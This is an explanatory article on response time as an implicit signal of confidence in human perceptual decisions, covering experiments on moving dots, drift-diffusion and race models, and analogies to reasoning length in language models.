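# Response Time and Reasoning Length as Implicit Signals of Confidence

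## Response time and confidence as two measures of one answer

Response time is the time between a question or stimulus and the answer. People usually answer faster when they are surer, and psychologists have studied this relation for more than a century, mostly with simple choices between two options. Many language models now write long reasoning before they answer, and researchers want to know whether the length of that reasoning also indicates how much to trust the answer.

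In an experiment from *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, 2016), human participants judge whether a cloud of moving dots is drifting left or right. Some of the dots drift together, while the rest move at random. When ready, the participant pushes a handle from a central position to one of four targets. Choosing a left or right target reports the direction, and choosing an upper or lower one reports whether confidence is high or low. The dots vanish as soon as the handle moves.

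One push of the hand gives a choice, a response time and a rated confidence. Rated confidence is a person's explicit report of how likely their answer is to be right. All four participants were faster and more accurate on the trials they marked as high confidence.

Some of the response time is not spent deciding, because the eye needs time to register the dots and the arm needs time to start moving. Van den Berg and colleagues fitted a model to estimate this non-decision time at between 0.41 and 0.46 seconds. The rest is decision time, which people spend weighing evidence. On the leading account, which Yeung and Summerfield (2012) review in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, people add up noisy evidence until they have enough to commit to an answer, which takes longer when the evidence is weak.

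### What a confidence signal is a signal of

An implicit confidence signal is a quantity that arises during answering, without any request for a confidence report, and varies with the chance that the answer is right. Response time in the dot experiment fits this definition. *Effective connectivity predicts distributed neural coding of perceptual decision confidence*, a brain-imaging study with the same kind of moving dots, uses response times as "a more objective confidence measure" alongside confidence ratings.

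That usage conflates the claims that the quantity predicts correctness, that it reflects the answerer's own uncertainty, and that the answerer uses it when judging how confident to be. The definition above requires only the first claim, and evidence for that claim does little to establish the other two.

When a participant gets tired late in a session, answers come more slowly and contain more mistakes. Slowness then predicts error, yet the participant may feel no less sure than before. A measure can also reflect uncertainty accurately and still miss errors. Caziot and Mamassian (2021), in *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, asked 16 observers whether a striped patch leaned to the left or right of vertical. Just before each patch, the observers saw another one, which on many trials was tilted by 20 degrees. Looking at a tilted pattern shifts the orientation that afterwards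 looks vertical. The observers then made a similar judgment about color and picked which of their two answers they trusted more. Both response time and confidence shifted with this change in perception. A tilt between true vertical and apparent vertical would tend to draw the same wrong answer repeatedly, with no more hesitation than any other tilt equally close to apparent vertical.

Caziot and Mamassian conclude that confidence is an estimate of whether one would give the same answer again, rather than whether that answer is correct. Their data fit this account well. In a task without a built-in bias, the two accounts make nearly the same predictions, which may be why the difference rarely comes up.

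To show that people use decision time to judge their confidence, a researcher has to change the time and keep everything else the same. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) came close to this in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*. Participants watched dots drifting up or down and answered with a single eye movement to a point on one of two bars. The bar they chose gave the direction, and the position along it gave their certainty. On half of the trials with the weakest motion, the experimenters played the most recent frames backwards for 160 milliseconds to cancel the evidence from those frames. This lengthened responses by about 220 milliseconds on average across five participants. People were less certain, but their accuracy did not change detectably. Kiani and colleagues grant that the backward frames only approximately return the decision to its earlier state,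 and the experiment could have missed a drop in accuracy of less than about 4.5 percentage points. Still, because the experimenters imposed the delay themselves, this is much better evidence than any correlation.

### Between questions, between attempts and between people

"Faster means surer" is also ambiguous because the comparison could be between answers to different questions, repeated answers to one question, or answers from different people.

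The correlation between response time and confidence tends to look strongest when it is calculated across different questions. In *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, experts judged whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. Across 200 pairs, average response time and average confidence had a correlation of −0.59. (Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that one quantity falls as the other rises.) The experts' difficulty ratings correlated at 0.71 with response time and −0.91 with confidence, so hard pairs probably make everyone slower and less confident. Average times therefore help identify hard pairs, but a court can't use them to decide whether one examiner's slow verdict deserves less trust than a colleague's quick verdict on the same pair.

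The relation between response time and confidence can also fail across questions because some questions need more work than others. Most people take longer to multiply 17 by 24 than to guess the capital of a country they have barely heard of, but they are more confident in the product.

Repeating one question removes that problem. Kiani and colleagues used an identical sequence of dots on a subset of trials, and participants were still less confident in their slower answers. Since the dots were the same each time, the variation must have come from the participants themselves. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* (2024) supports this with a preregistered test of 47 people that controlled statistically for the evidence they had seen and whether they were right. When people chose when to answer, confidence still fell as response time increased. Response time is a poor sign of doubt, though,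 when a question is so easy that timing varies only because people blink or their minds wander.

Comparing people is the riskiest of these exercises. People differ in how much accuracy they will give up for speed, and Heitz (2014) points out in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* that an average response time reflects both this preference and the difficulty of the task. People also differ in how they use a rating scale. In the study by van den Berg and colleagues, participants could earn the most points by reporting high confidence whenever they thought they had better than a two-thirds chance of being right. The four participants in the main analysis seem to have set their thresholds between 0.71 and 0.78, while a fifth participant reported high confidence on more than 95 percent of trials.

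The relationship between speed and confidence within each person can reverse when people are compared with each other. In a hypothetical example, Anna answers easy questions in 0.5 seconds with 80 percent confidence and hard ones in 0.7 seconds with 60 percent confidence. Ben answers easy questions in 1.5 seconds with 90 percent confidence and hard ones in 2 seconds with 70 percent confidence. Both are faster when they are more confident. But with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, Ben is slower and more confident on average, at 1.75 seconds and 80 percent, compared with 0.6 seconds and 70 percent for Anna.

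Even rated confidence is a weak guide to which people are more accurate. Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev (2022), in *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy*, compared each participant's average confidence with their average accuracy across 213 datasets and found a correlation of only 0.22. The correlation was higher in memory tasks (0.35) than in perception tasks (0.13). Average speed also depends on how cautious each person is, so there is little reason to expect it to be a better guide.

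Response time tracks confidence more closely when each person serves as their own baseline. *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of asymmetries in visual perception, calculated how much each participant's confidence and response time differed between the two possible responses in a task. Across seven experiments, participants with a larger difference in confidence tended to have a larger difference in response time. Comparing each person's two responses removed most of the effect of some people being generally faster or more confident than others.

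### From Henmon to the Confidence Database

*The Psychology of Confidence* (Trow, 1923) reviews early experiments that found these personal differences. In 1892 Fullerton and Cattell found that some observers were confident only when they were right, while others were often confident and wrong. In 1895 Griffing reported that between one in fifty and one in three confident judgments were wrong, depending on the person.

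The study of time and accuracy in choices goes back to V. A. C. Henmon, who in 1911 showed people two lines of slightly different length and had them press a left or right button to indicate the longer (or the shorter) one. He then grouped the answers by response time and calculated the accuracy of each group, which Heitz describes as the first analysis of its kind. Accuracy varied systematically with response time, but by Trow's account, Henmon concluded that the relation between confidence and accuracy varied from person to person, with no clear central tendency. Volkmann studied the relation between the time of a judgment and its certainty in 1934, and Johnson published a monograph on it in 1939, *Confidence and speed in the two-category judgment*. Trow had earlier listed speed of decision among the untrustworthy signs by which people judge one another's confidence, and that seems right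 given what happens in comparisons between people.

None of these studies could give a precise estimate of how strong the relation usually is. *The Confidence Database* (2020), by Rahnev, Desender and colleagues, provided one from a large pool of shared data. They used the 76 datasets, with 4,089 participants, that recorded separate times for the choice and the confidence rating, and left out experiments in which a single button press gave both. They also dropped trials on which either response took longer than five seconds. They then calculated the correlation between confidence and response time across each participant's trials. The average was −0.24, and the large sample made the margin of error small (99.9 percent confidence interval −0.25 to −0.23). Rahnev and colleagues call the effect medium to large by the standards of psychology. An experiment with only nine participants would have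 a more than 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Response time is a weak guide to confidence in any single answer. The two measures share about 6 percent of their variation, which is the square of their correlation. The correlation also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 0.21. If the individual values roughly follow a bell curve, about one person in eight showed no negative relation, though some of that spread will be noise from people who completed few trials.

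Rahnev and colleagues computed the −0.24 figure within each participant, so it does not reflect differences between people. But where an experiment mixed easy and hard items, the figure combines differences between questions with differences between attempts at equally hard questions. The exceptions, in which speed does not track confidence at all, occur under particular testing conditions.

### Ranking answers and stating probabilities

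Researchers commonly use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a signal separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal's correlation with rated confidence does not show how well it separates the two.

Suppose a person gives three correct answers, in 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4 seconds, and two wrong ones, in 1.1 and 1.9 seconds. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one makes six pairs. The correct answer was faster in all of them except the pair of 1.4 and 1.1 seconds, so the AUROC of speed is 5/6, or about 0.83. A signal that ranked at random would score 0.5 and a perfect one would score 1. The curve in the name plots the share of correct answers that pass a cut-off against the share of wrong answers that pass it, as the cut-off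 moves through all values of the signal.

The AUROC depends on what counts as correct. Caziot and Mamassian simulated an observer with a biased sense of vertical and got a lower AUROC when they scored confidence against the truth than when they scored it against the answer the observer would usually give. A low AUROC can therefore come from biased perception as well as from poor insight into one's own doubt.

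Calibration is how closely people's stated probabilities of being right match how often they are right. Baranski and Petrusic tested it by having people make perceptual comparisons and state, after each response, the probability that it was correct. If someone says "80 percent" for ten responses, those statements are well calibrated when eight of the responses are correct and overconfident when only six are.

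Stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Someone who says "70 percent" after every answer and is right 70 percent of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Response time can rank answers, but 1.4 seconds is not a probability, so its calibration can't be measured until someone works out how often answers at that speed are right. A conversion worked out for one person can be badly off for another.

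### The corresponding terms for language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Token probability is the probability it gives to the text it produces, including its answer. Many recent models have also gone through reasoning post-training, which follows the initial training on text and teaches them to produce a long reasoning trace before the final answer. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in that trace. A user can also ask the model how sure it is, and the reply, in words or numbers, is its verbalized confidence.

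In this comparison, a model's verbalized confidence corresponds to a person's confidence rating, and reasoning length may correspond to response time. Both reasoning length and response time can be measured for every answer without asking for anything extra. Token probability is harder to match with anything in the dot experiment, because the experimenter sees the push of the hand but can't measure how close the person came to choosing the other target.

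The comparisons used for response time apply to reasoning length with little change. A researcher can compare reasoning length across questions, across models, or across repeated attempts at the same question. Repeated attempts are easy to collect because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce a trace of 400 tokens on one run and 4,000 on the next.

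## How decision time carries confidence in the drift-diffusion model

People take different amounts of time to answer the same question, even when they see an identical display of dots on every trial. The drift-diffusion model attributes this variation to noise in the evidence. As Yeung and Summerfield describe, researchers have applied the model to perception, memory retrieval and economic choices, and it accounts well for error rates and response times. It accounts for confidence less easily. In the simplest version of the model, decision time carries no information about whether an answer is right. It becomes informative when questions differ in difficulty and the person can't tell in advance how hard each one is.

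### A running total between two bounds

The model has one running total of evidence, x. A positive total favors one answer, such as "the dots are moving right", and a negative total favors the other. The total starts at zero, and over a very short time dt it changes by

dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the drift rate, the average evidence per unit of time, which is positive when the dots move right and negative when they move left. The term s dW is the noise, a random step with mean zero and variance s² dt. The person answers "right" when x reaches an upper bound at +a and "left" when it reaches a lower bound at −a.

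In moving-dot tasks, researchers often make the drift proportional to the share of dots that move together, as in *Counterfactual Reasoning Underlies the Learning of Priors in Decision Making*. *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise* gives the usual psychological interpretation, in which drift reflects how easy a task is, or how quickly a person takes in information, and the distance between the bounds reflects caution.

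The model's accuracy follows from a fact about averages. Suppose the dots are moving right, so that +a is the correct bound. While the process runs, the average of exp(−2vx/s²) stays at 1, because the drift lowers it exactly as fast as the noise raises it. At the end, x equals +a with probability P and −a with probability 1 − P, so

P exp(−2va/s²) + (1 − P) exp(2va/s²) = 1

Solving for P gives

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

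The mean decision time comes from the average of x itself. This grows by v per unit of time, so at the end it equals v times the mean decision time. It must also equal aP − a(1 − P), since x can only finish at one of the two bounds. Setting these equal gives

mean decision time = (a/v) tanh(va/s²)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, climbs from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows.

With v = a = s = 1, the model is right 88 percent of the time and takes 0.76 time units on average (0.76 seconds if v measures evidence per second). Halving the drift to 0.5 lowers accuracy to 73 percent and lengthens the average decision to 0.92. Doubling it to 2 raises accuracy to 98 percent and shortens the average decision to 0.48. Harder questions, which have lower drift, therefore produce slower answers and more errors. This difference alone makes faster answers more accurate on average across a set of questions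 of mixed difficulty.

### The constant-confidence puzzle

In this model, a decision ends when the accumulated evidence reaches the threshold a, so a 0.3-second decision and a 3-second decision end with the same amount of evidence. Yeung and Summerfield point out that if people read their confidence directly from that total, they would be equally confident every time. People can't read it from the drift rate either, because if they could observe the drift rate directly, they wouldn't need to accumulate evidence.

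It is tempting to reply that people could take the elapsed time into account as well. But if all questions are equally hard and the person knows how hard they are, elapsed time adds nothing. Suppose the drift is either +m or −m, and the person knows m but not the sign. The probability of a path that reaches x after time t, given a drift of v, is proportional to

exp(vx/s² − v²t/(2s²))

Time appears only in the second term, which is the same for +m and −m, so it cancels when the person compares the two. An answer given at the bound therefore has probability 1/(1 + exp(−2ma/s²)) of being right, however long it took. With m = a = s = 1, this is 0.88, the same as the overall accuracy.

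Actual accuracy is also constant across decision times. At a single level of difficulty, right and wrong answers have the same distribution of decision times, so the fastest and slowest answers are both right 88 percent of the time. Using speed to tell right answers from wrong ones would therefore give an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

### Confidence when difficulty is unknown

Most experiments mix easy and hard trials, and outside the laboratory people rarely know in advance how hard a question will be. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* explains why decision time is useful in these cases. Someone who gathers ten units of evidence in one second is probably on an easier trial than someone who needs two seconds to gather them, and should be more confident.

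To put a number on this, suppose that v varies from question to question according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation h. The sign of v decides which answer is right, and its size decides how easy the question is. The person knows h, but not the value of v on the current question. Before any evidence arrives, the probability of a given v is proportional to exp(−v²/(2h²)). Multiplying this by the probability of the path gives

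exp(vx/s² − v²t/(2s²) − v²/(2h²))

The exponent is quadratic in v, so the person's updated belief about the drift is also a normal distribution. Completing the square gives

mean = h²x / (s² + h²t)

variance = s²h² / (s² + h²t)

The bounds don't change this calculation, because the moment of stopping depends on the evidence and not directly on the hidden v. Once x has reached +a and the person has answered "right", confidence is the probability that v is greater than zero. For a normal distribution, this is Φ(mean / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Substituting x = a gives

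confidence = Φ( ah / (s √(s² + h²t)) )

With a = h = s = 1, confidence is 0.81 for an answer at t = 0.25, 0.76 at t = 1 and 0.69 at t = 3. The evidence is the same each time, but the estimated drift falls from 0.8 to 0.5 to 0.25. The person also becomes surer of the drift's size, as its standard deviation shrinks from 0.89 to 0.71 to 0.5. Because the estimate falls faster than the standard deviation, more of the distribution lies on the wrong side of zero. A person who has taken a long time to decide therefore has good reason to think the question is hard but only weak reason to prefer one answer.

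These probabilities are calibrated for the mixture as a whole, so 76 percent of all answers given at t = 1 are correct, but they aren't calibrated for any single level of difficulty. Among questions with a drift of 1, accuracy is 88 percent at every decision time, while confidence keeps falling as decision time increases because the person doesn't know the drift is 1. So when people are less confident in their slower answers to an identical stimulus, those answers aren't necessarily less accurate.

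In this model, how well decision time predicts correctness depends heavily on how much the questions vary in difficulty. With a = h = s = 1, numerical integration over all the questions gives an overall accuracy of about 78 percent, but an AUROC of only about 0.55 for decision time. Many slow answers are right, and many quick ones are quick because noise pushed the decision toward the right or wrong answer. Tripling h widens the range of difficulty and raises the AUROC to about 0.7, because many more questions are then easy enough to answer quickly and correctly. So when questions differ little in difficulty compared with the noise, decision time can be a poor guide to correctness, even for an ideal observer who times every decision perfectly.

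Confidence falls with response time when people choose when to answer, but it rises with viewing time when the experimenter sets it. In the second case, no bound stops the evidence at a, so it keeps growing. For a drift of 1, x is about equal to t on a typical trial, and putting t in place of a in the formula gives a confidence of 0.59 at t = 0.25, 0.76 at t = 1 and 0.93 at t = 3. *A theory of decision-making using diffusion-to-bound models* derives explicit expressions for confidence in models of this kind and obtains both trends.

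### Bounds that fall with time

A person might also settle for less evidence as a decision takes longer. If a long wait has produced little evidence, the question is probably hard, and waiting longer would take more time for little gain. Lowering the bound over time can therefore be the best policy when difficulty is unknown. *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* reviews the experiments on whether people and animals do this and finds the evidence mixed.

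The only change to the formula is that a becomes the height of the bound at the moment of the answer. The table uses a bound that starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 per unit of time, with h = s = 1. In the columns for known difficulty, the drift is 1 or −1.

| Decision time | Known difficulty, constant bound | Known difficulty, falling bound | Unknown difficulty, constant bound | Unknown difficulty, falling bound |
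|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

A falling bound makes confidence decline more steeply with decision time, and it produces a decline even when the person knows the difficulty. It also makes slow answers less accurate at a single level of difficulty, which uncertainty about difficulty can't do. If accuracy falls with response time on repeats of one question, the cause may be a falling bound, or it may be wandering attention, which makes the drift vary between repeats.

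### Monkeys that could decline to answer

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, looked for this kind of calculation in the brain. Two rhesus monkeys watched moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds and, after a delay, reported the direction with an eye movement to one of two targets. A correct answer earned a drink and a wrong one earned nothing. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Choosing it guaranteed a reward about 80 percent of the usual size. Because the monkeys couldn't know beforehand whether it would appear, they had to decide on a direction in every trial.

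The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on trials that didn't offer it, at almost every combination of motion strength and viewing time. If they had only learned to avoid difficult displays, they would not have been more accurate when they turned down the offer on displays of equal difficulty. The improvement also appeared when the experimenters repeated exactly the same sequence of dots, so the monkeys must have been responding partly to variation in their own processing.

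Kiani and Shadlen also recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the brain involved in planning eye movements. Each neuron fired strongly before the monkey chose the target in the part of the visual field that the neuron covered, and weakly before it chose the opposite target. On trials where the monkey later took the sure reward, firing settled at an intermediate level before the sure target appeared. Firing rates varied too little from trial to trial for this intermediate average to have come from a mix of high-firing and low-firing trials. Another 19 neurons covered the location of the sure target, and their activity did not predict the monkey's decision until that target appeared, so the intermediate firing is unlikely to have reflected attention shifting toward where the sure target might appear.

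These recordings are good evidence that one quantity in the brain underlies both the choice and the willingness to bet on it, but much weaker evidence that the monkeys used elapsed time. Kiani and Shadlen fitted a drift-diffusion model in which a monkey took the sure reward whenever the odds of being correct, calculated from both accumulated evidence and elapsed time, fell below a criterion. They fitted the model's three parameters to the rate of sure choices and to accuracy on trials without the offer. The model then predicted accuracy on trials where the monkey declined the offer, accounting for 95 percent of the variation across conditions. But a monkey that ignored time and took the sure reward whenever the evidence fell short of a fixed amount might have behaved in much the same way, and Kiani and Shadlen report no comparison with such a model.

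The design also makes it hard to isolate an effect of time. The experimenters set the viewing time, and longer viewing brought more evidence, so the monkeys became more willing to bet as time passed. Viewing time also wasn't a reliable measure of decision time. On trials that lasted at least 400 milliseconds, the motion in roughly the first 400 milliseconds influenced the choice most, which suggests the monkeys had often decided before the dots disappeared.

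Kiani and Shadlen found some indirect evidence that decision time contributes to confidence. When firing built up at closer to its average rate while the dots were moving, the monkeys were more likely to take the sure reward, even after accounting for the level of firing later in the trial. A steeper buildup would reach a bound sooner, but it could also mean that the monkey's brain had registered stronger evidence. Yeung and Summerfield point out that firing during the delay had a separate influence on the bet. They suggest that the information behind the monkeys' confidence may not all have come from the period when the dots were visible.

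### Lengthening a decision from outside

In their 2014 study of people, Kiani and colleagues let participants decide when to answer. Participants reported both the direction and their certainty with a single eye movement, so they could not use later evidence for the certainty report alone. Six people each completed at least 1,400 trials, with between 0 and 51.2 percent of the dots moving together. After each answer, a sound indicated whether they were right, so they had many chances to learn how often their slow answers were wrong.

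All six participants were less certain of slower answers at a given motion strength, and also less certain of slower errors. Five of the six were more certain of their errors when the motion was stronger, and van den Berg and colleagues found the same in three of their four participants. The drift-diffusion model with a constant bound offers a simple explanation for why people were more certain of these errors, even though stronger evidence for the right answer ought to make them doubt a wrong one. In this model, errors take as long as correct answers at any given difficulty, and strong motion makes both faster. If people take speed as a sign that a question is easy, they will be more certain of an error on strong motion than of one on weak motion.

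None of this proves that people use elapsed time to judge their confidence. They might judge the strength of the motion in some other way, and weak motion could then make their answers both slow and uncertain. The backward frames help distinguish these explanations because, in the model, canceling some of the evidence increases t without changing a. Confidence should therefore drop only in people who take elapsed time into account.

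The backward frames lowered confidence. Accuracy also seemed to dip slightly, though not by a statistically reliable amount, so Kiani and colleagues estimated how much certainty each participant would lose from a dip of that size, based on how the person's certainty varied with accuracy on ordinary trials. Four of the five participants lost more than this estimate. The loss was also about what the extra response time would predict, because certainty fell with response time at the same rate with or without backward frames. The frames lowered certainty even when no dots moved together, although this was clear only after pooling the participants. A loss of accuracy can't explain that result, because those trials had no right answer.

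The backward frames add time, but they also show motion opposite to what the person has just seen. An ideal observer in the drift-diffusion model would consider only the final total of evidence and the elapsed time, but a real person may become less confident because the evidence seemed to change direction. A blank pause would have added time without any contrary motion, though it might also have prompted people to stop and answer. Elapsed time is the simpler explanation because it accounts for both why confidence drops and by how much, but the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the change in direction.

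Decision time was not the only influence on confidence. Among answers that took equally long, all six participants were more certain when the motion was stronger. If the total always ends exactly at the bound and confidence depends only on that total and the decision time, answers that took equally long should feel equally certain. Kiani and colleagues therefore fitted their data with two accumulators, so that confidence could also depend on the evidence in the losing one.

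### Fitting confidence one answer at a time

*Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions* kept to a single running total of evidence and tested whether it could match confidence in detail. An earlier extension of the drift-diffusion model, two-stage dynamic signal detection, explained differences in confidence by letting evidence build up after the choice and letting the drift vary from trial to trial. But confidence fell less steeply with response time in that model than it did in people.

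In the 2024 experiment, 48 people judged which of two patches contained more dots on average. The numbers changed every 50 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 220 dots around averages that differed by only 90. That difference was the same on every trial, so average difficulty was too. This is a hard test for the model, because there was no mixture of easy and hard displays to make slow answers worse. In half of the blocks, people answered when they were ready. In the other half, they had to wait until the dots disappeared, at times the experimenters matched to each person's response times. Each person completed 640 trials and rated their confidence after every choice.

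All the models in the comparison included evidence that was still being processed when the person answered. The researchers estimated the processing delay by finding how long before the response the dots stopped affecting the choice, and the median was 300 milliseconds. Evidence from this period comes too late to affect the choice but can still affect a confidence rating given afterward.

This led to a test of one part of the constant-confidence puzzle. If every decision ends at a bound, the total evidence at that point is always the same, so evidence that comes before the decision should add little to confidence once response time is taken into account. Late evidence isn't limited in this way. When people answered in their own time, early evidence had a clearly smaller effect on confidence than late evidence. In the blocks where people had to wait, early evidence mattered more, as it should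 when there is no bound.

The models differed in how they turned the total into confidence. In some, confidence depended only on the total. In others, the observer also discounted it for time. The discount takes a slightly different form here from the formula above, because the average drift is known except for its sign. If the drift on each trial varies with a standard deviation of h around either +m or −m, the log odds in favor of "right" are 2mx/(s² + h²t). When only the ranking of confidence ratings matters, this is equivalent to

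x / (1 − γ + γt)

where γ runs from 0 to 1 and grows with the amount of variation in drift that the observer believes in. At γ = 0 time has no effect. At γ = 0.5, two units of evidence for the chosen answer count as 2 after one second but only as 1 after three seconds. A calibrated observer uses the value of γ that fits the actual variation, while a miscalibrated observer may discount for time too much or too little.

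Combining these options with variable or constant drift and with constant or falling bounds gave ten distinct models. The researchers fitted them to more than 30,000 individual ratings, which required calculating the probability of each rating given the exact dots on that trial. Calder-Travis, Bogacz and Yeung (2023), in *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks*, had already derived approximations that make the calculation fast enough to be practical.

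The four models with a miscalibrated discount predicted new ratings best. By one statistical estimate, they describe about 82 percent of people. The simplest of the four, with a constant bound and no variation in drift, worked best for most people. It reproduced the fall in confidence with response time when people chose when to answer. When people had to wait for the dots to disappear, to the researchers' surprise, confidence didn't change reliably with viewing time, although longer viewing gave them more evidence and earlier experiments had found a rise. The model reproduced this too, because its excessive discount cancels the benefit of the extra evidence. The best of the calibrated models did nearly as well when people chose when to answer, but it wrongly predicted that confidence would rise with viewing time.

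The researchers suggest that people mistook the rapid fluctuations within each display for differences in difficulty between displays. This is plausible because participants learned only how many answers they had got right, at the end of each block. The excessive discount may therefore be specific to this task. Participants in Kiani and colleagues' experiment, who heard after every answer whether it was right, might have learned a more accurate discount.

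The best model described people's choices less well than their confidence. The researchers had fitted it only to confidence ratings, taking the choices and response times as given. When they simulated choices with the same settings, accuracy stayed level across response times, as it must with a constant bound and constant drift. But people's slower answers were less accurate when they chose when to respond, so they had some reason to be less confident in those answers. Because the model gives them no such reason, it must overstate their error. A second fit that also encouraged realistic choices and response times described the ratings almost as well, but the researchers acknowledge that it was not systematic. They think variation in drift may matter once someone can fit choices, response times and confidence together, which currently takes too much computing.

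The model also underestimated the influence of the first dots in each display. More seriously for the theory, the researchers didn't compare their discount with a rule of thumb, such as "trust quick answers more", that people might combine flexibly with other cues. They accept that their results aren't strong evidence that people do a truly Bayesian calculation. The results support the claim that people lower their confidence in slow answers, but don't show how they do it.

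A model that matches average ratings well may still predict single ratings poorly. The researchers sorted each person's ratings into four groups of about equal size and measured the probability each model gave to the group that each rating fell in. The best model's score corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.26, compared with 0.25 for guessing evenly among the four groups. Much of the variation in ratings evidently comes from factors other than the evidence and the decision time, at least when all the trials are equally hard on average.

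Finally, a single running total of evidence still doesn't easily explain Kiani and colleagues' finding that stronger motion raised certainty among answers that took equally long. When one movement reports both choice and confidence, there may be no late evidence to separate these answers. The researchers point out that delays in seeing and moving probably vary from trial to trial, so equal response times can include different decision times. The answer based on stronger evidence probably had the shorter decision time. Their data can't show whether that variation is large enough to explain the whole effect.

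## How race models read confidence from the losing alternative

A race model gives each option its own accumulator, instead of using one running total for both, and the first accumulator to reach its bound determines both the choice and the decision time. The winning total is always at its bound when the decision is made, but the losing total may be far from its bound or close to it. Two answers can therefore take equally long and still deserve different levels of confidence.

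In 1979 the psychologist Douglas Vickers proposed that confidence depends on the balance of evidence, the gap between the two accumulators at the moment of choice. *Human VMPFC encodes early signatures of confidence in perceptual decisions*, a study of brain activity during judgments of moving dots, calculates it as the absolute difference between the two totals. If the bound is 10, the balance is 7 when the losing accumulator has reached 3, but only 1 when it has reached 9. In the second case, slightly different noise could have reversed the choice.

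### A race to five votes

Suppose evidence comes in separate samples, and each sample adds one vote to one of two options. The vote goes to the right option with probability 0.6 and to the wrong one with probability 0.4. The first option to get five votes wins. Before any samples come in, both options are equally likely to be right.

Say the loser has k votes at the end. Any particular sequence of votes with this result has probability 0.6⁵ × 0.4ᵏ if the winner is right and 0.4⁵ × 0.6ᵏ if the winner is wrong. Dividing one by the other gives

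odds that the winner is right = 1.5^(5 − k)

The exponent is the balance of evidence. If the decision took six samples and the loser has 1 vote, the odds are about 5 to 1 and confidence should be 0.84. If it took nine samples and the loser has 4 votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and confidence should be 0.60.

Because the winner always has five votes, the number of samples is always 5 + k, where k is the loser's votes. Someone who counted the samples but never saw the votes could work out the same confidence. Elapsed time is informative even though every question is equally hard and the person knows how hard. The right option wins 73 percent of the time, and using speed to tell right answers from wrong ones gives an AUROC of about 0.63.

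If only the stopping rule changes, so that voting continues until one option leads by three, a decision can end at 3 to 0 or at 6 to 3. The three extra votes on each side cancel out, so the odds are always 1.5³ and confidence is 0.77. This is a simple version of the drift-diffusion rule, which also gives constant confidence when the difficulty is known.

The table compares the two rules. In the mixed-difficulty columns, half of the questions are easier, and each sample for those questions favors the right option with probability 0.8. The person doesn't know which questions are the easier ones.

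| Samples | Race to five, known difficulty | Lead of three, known difficulty | Race to five, mixed difficulty | Lead of three, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 (5 to 0) | 0.77 (4 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.77 (5 to 2) | 0.77 (5 to 2) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.60 (5 to 4) | 0.77 (6 to 3) | 0.63 | 0.85 |

A decision that takes seven samples ends at 5 to 2 under both rules, and confidence is the same because a given set of votes implies the same confidence whichever rule produced it. But the rule does affect which votes go with a given time. A decision that takes nine samples ends at 5 to 4 if the person stops when one answer has five votes, and at 6 to 3 if they stop when one answer leads by three. Interpreting a slow answer therefore requires knowing why the person stopped. The same would be true of someone who samples answers from a language model until one of them has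 come up five times.

### Independent and anticorrelated accumulators

In an independent race, each accumulator has its own noise, so a lucky run for "left" doesn't slow "right". In an anticorrelated race, the same evidence counts for one option and against the other, so one total tends to fall when the other rises. *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision* describes a variant inspired by Vickers that resembles the race to five votes. At each step, the model adds the difference between the left and right signals only to the accumulator for the stronger signal.

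The correlation between the two accumulators' noise determines how much the loser's total can add to confidence. If the accumulators have opposite drifts and perfectly anticorrelated noise, the loser's total is always the negative of the winner's. The balance of evidence is then the same for every decision, and the race is a drift-diffusion model. With a weaker correlation, the loser's final total can vary from one decision to the next.

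To see how the loser's total combines with elapsed time, let the drifts be v and −v, let each accumulator's noise have a variance of 1 per unit of time, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. For a balance of evidence D after time t, the probability of the evidence given v is proportional to

exp( (vD − v²t) / (1 − ρ) )

As in the drift-diffusion model, the term with t cancels if the person knows the size of v, so confidence depends only on D. If v instead varies between questions, with a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation h,

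confidence = Φ( D / ((1 − ρ) √(1/h² + 2t/(1 − ρ))) )

With a bound of 1, h = 1 and ρ = −0.71, a loser that finishes at −1 gives a confidence of 0.82 at t = 0.5 and 0.74 at t = 2. A loser that finishes at 0 gives 0.68 and 0.63 at the same times. Confidence is therefore lower when the loser finishes closer to the bound and, for a given finishing point, when the decision takes longer.

In this race, unlike the race to five votes, totals can fall as well as rise. The wrong option can win late only if the right one, which rises on average, has still not reached its bound, and that becomes less and less likely over time. With independent accumulators, a known drift of 1 and a bound of 1, answers at t = 0.25 are right 89 percent of the time and answers at t = 1 are right 95 percent of the time. In the race to five votes, a slow decision instead gives the loser time to catch up. So at a single level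 of difficulty, slower answers can be less likely to be right in one race model and more likely to be right in another.

### From the loser's total and elapsed time to the odds

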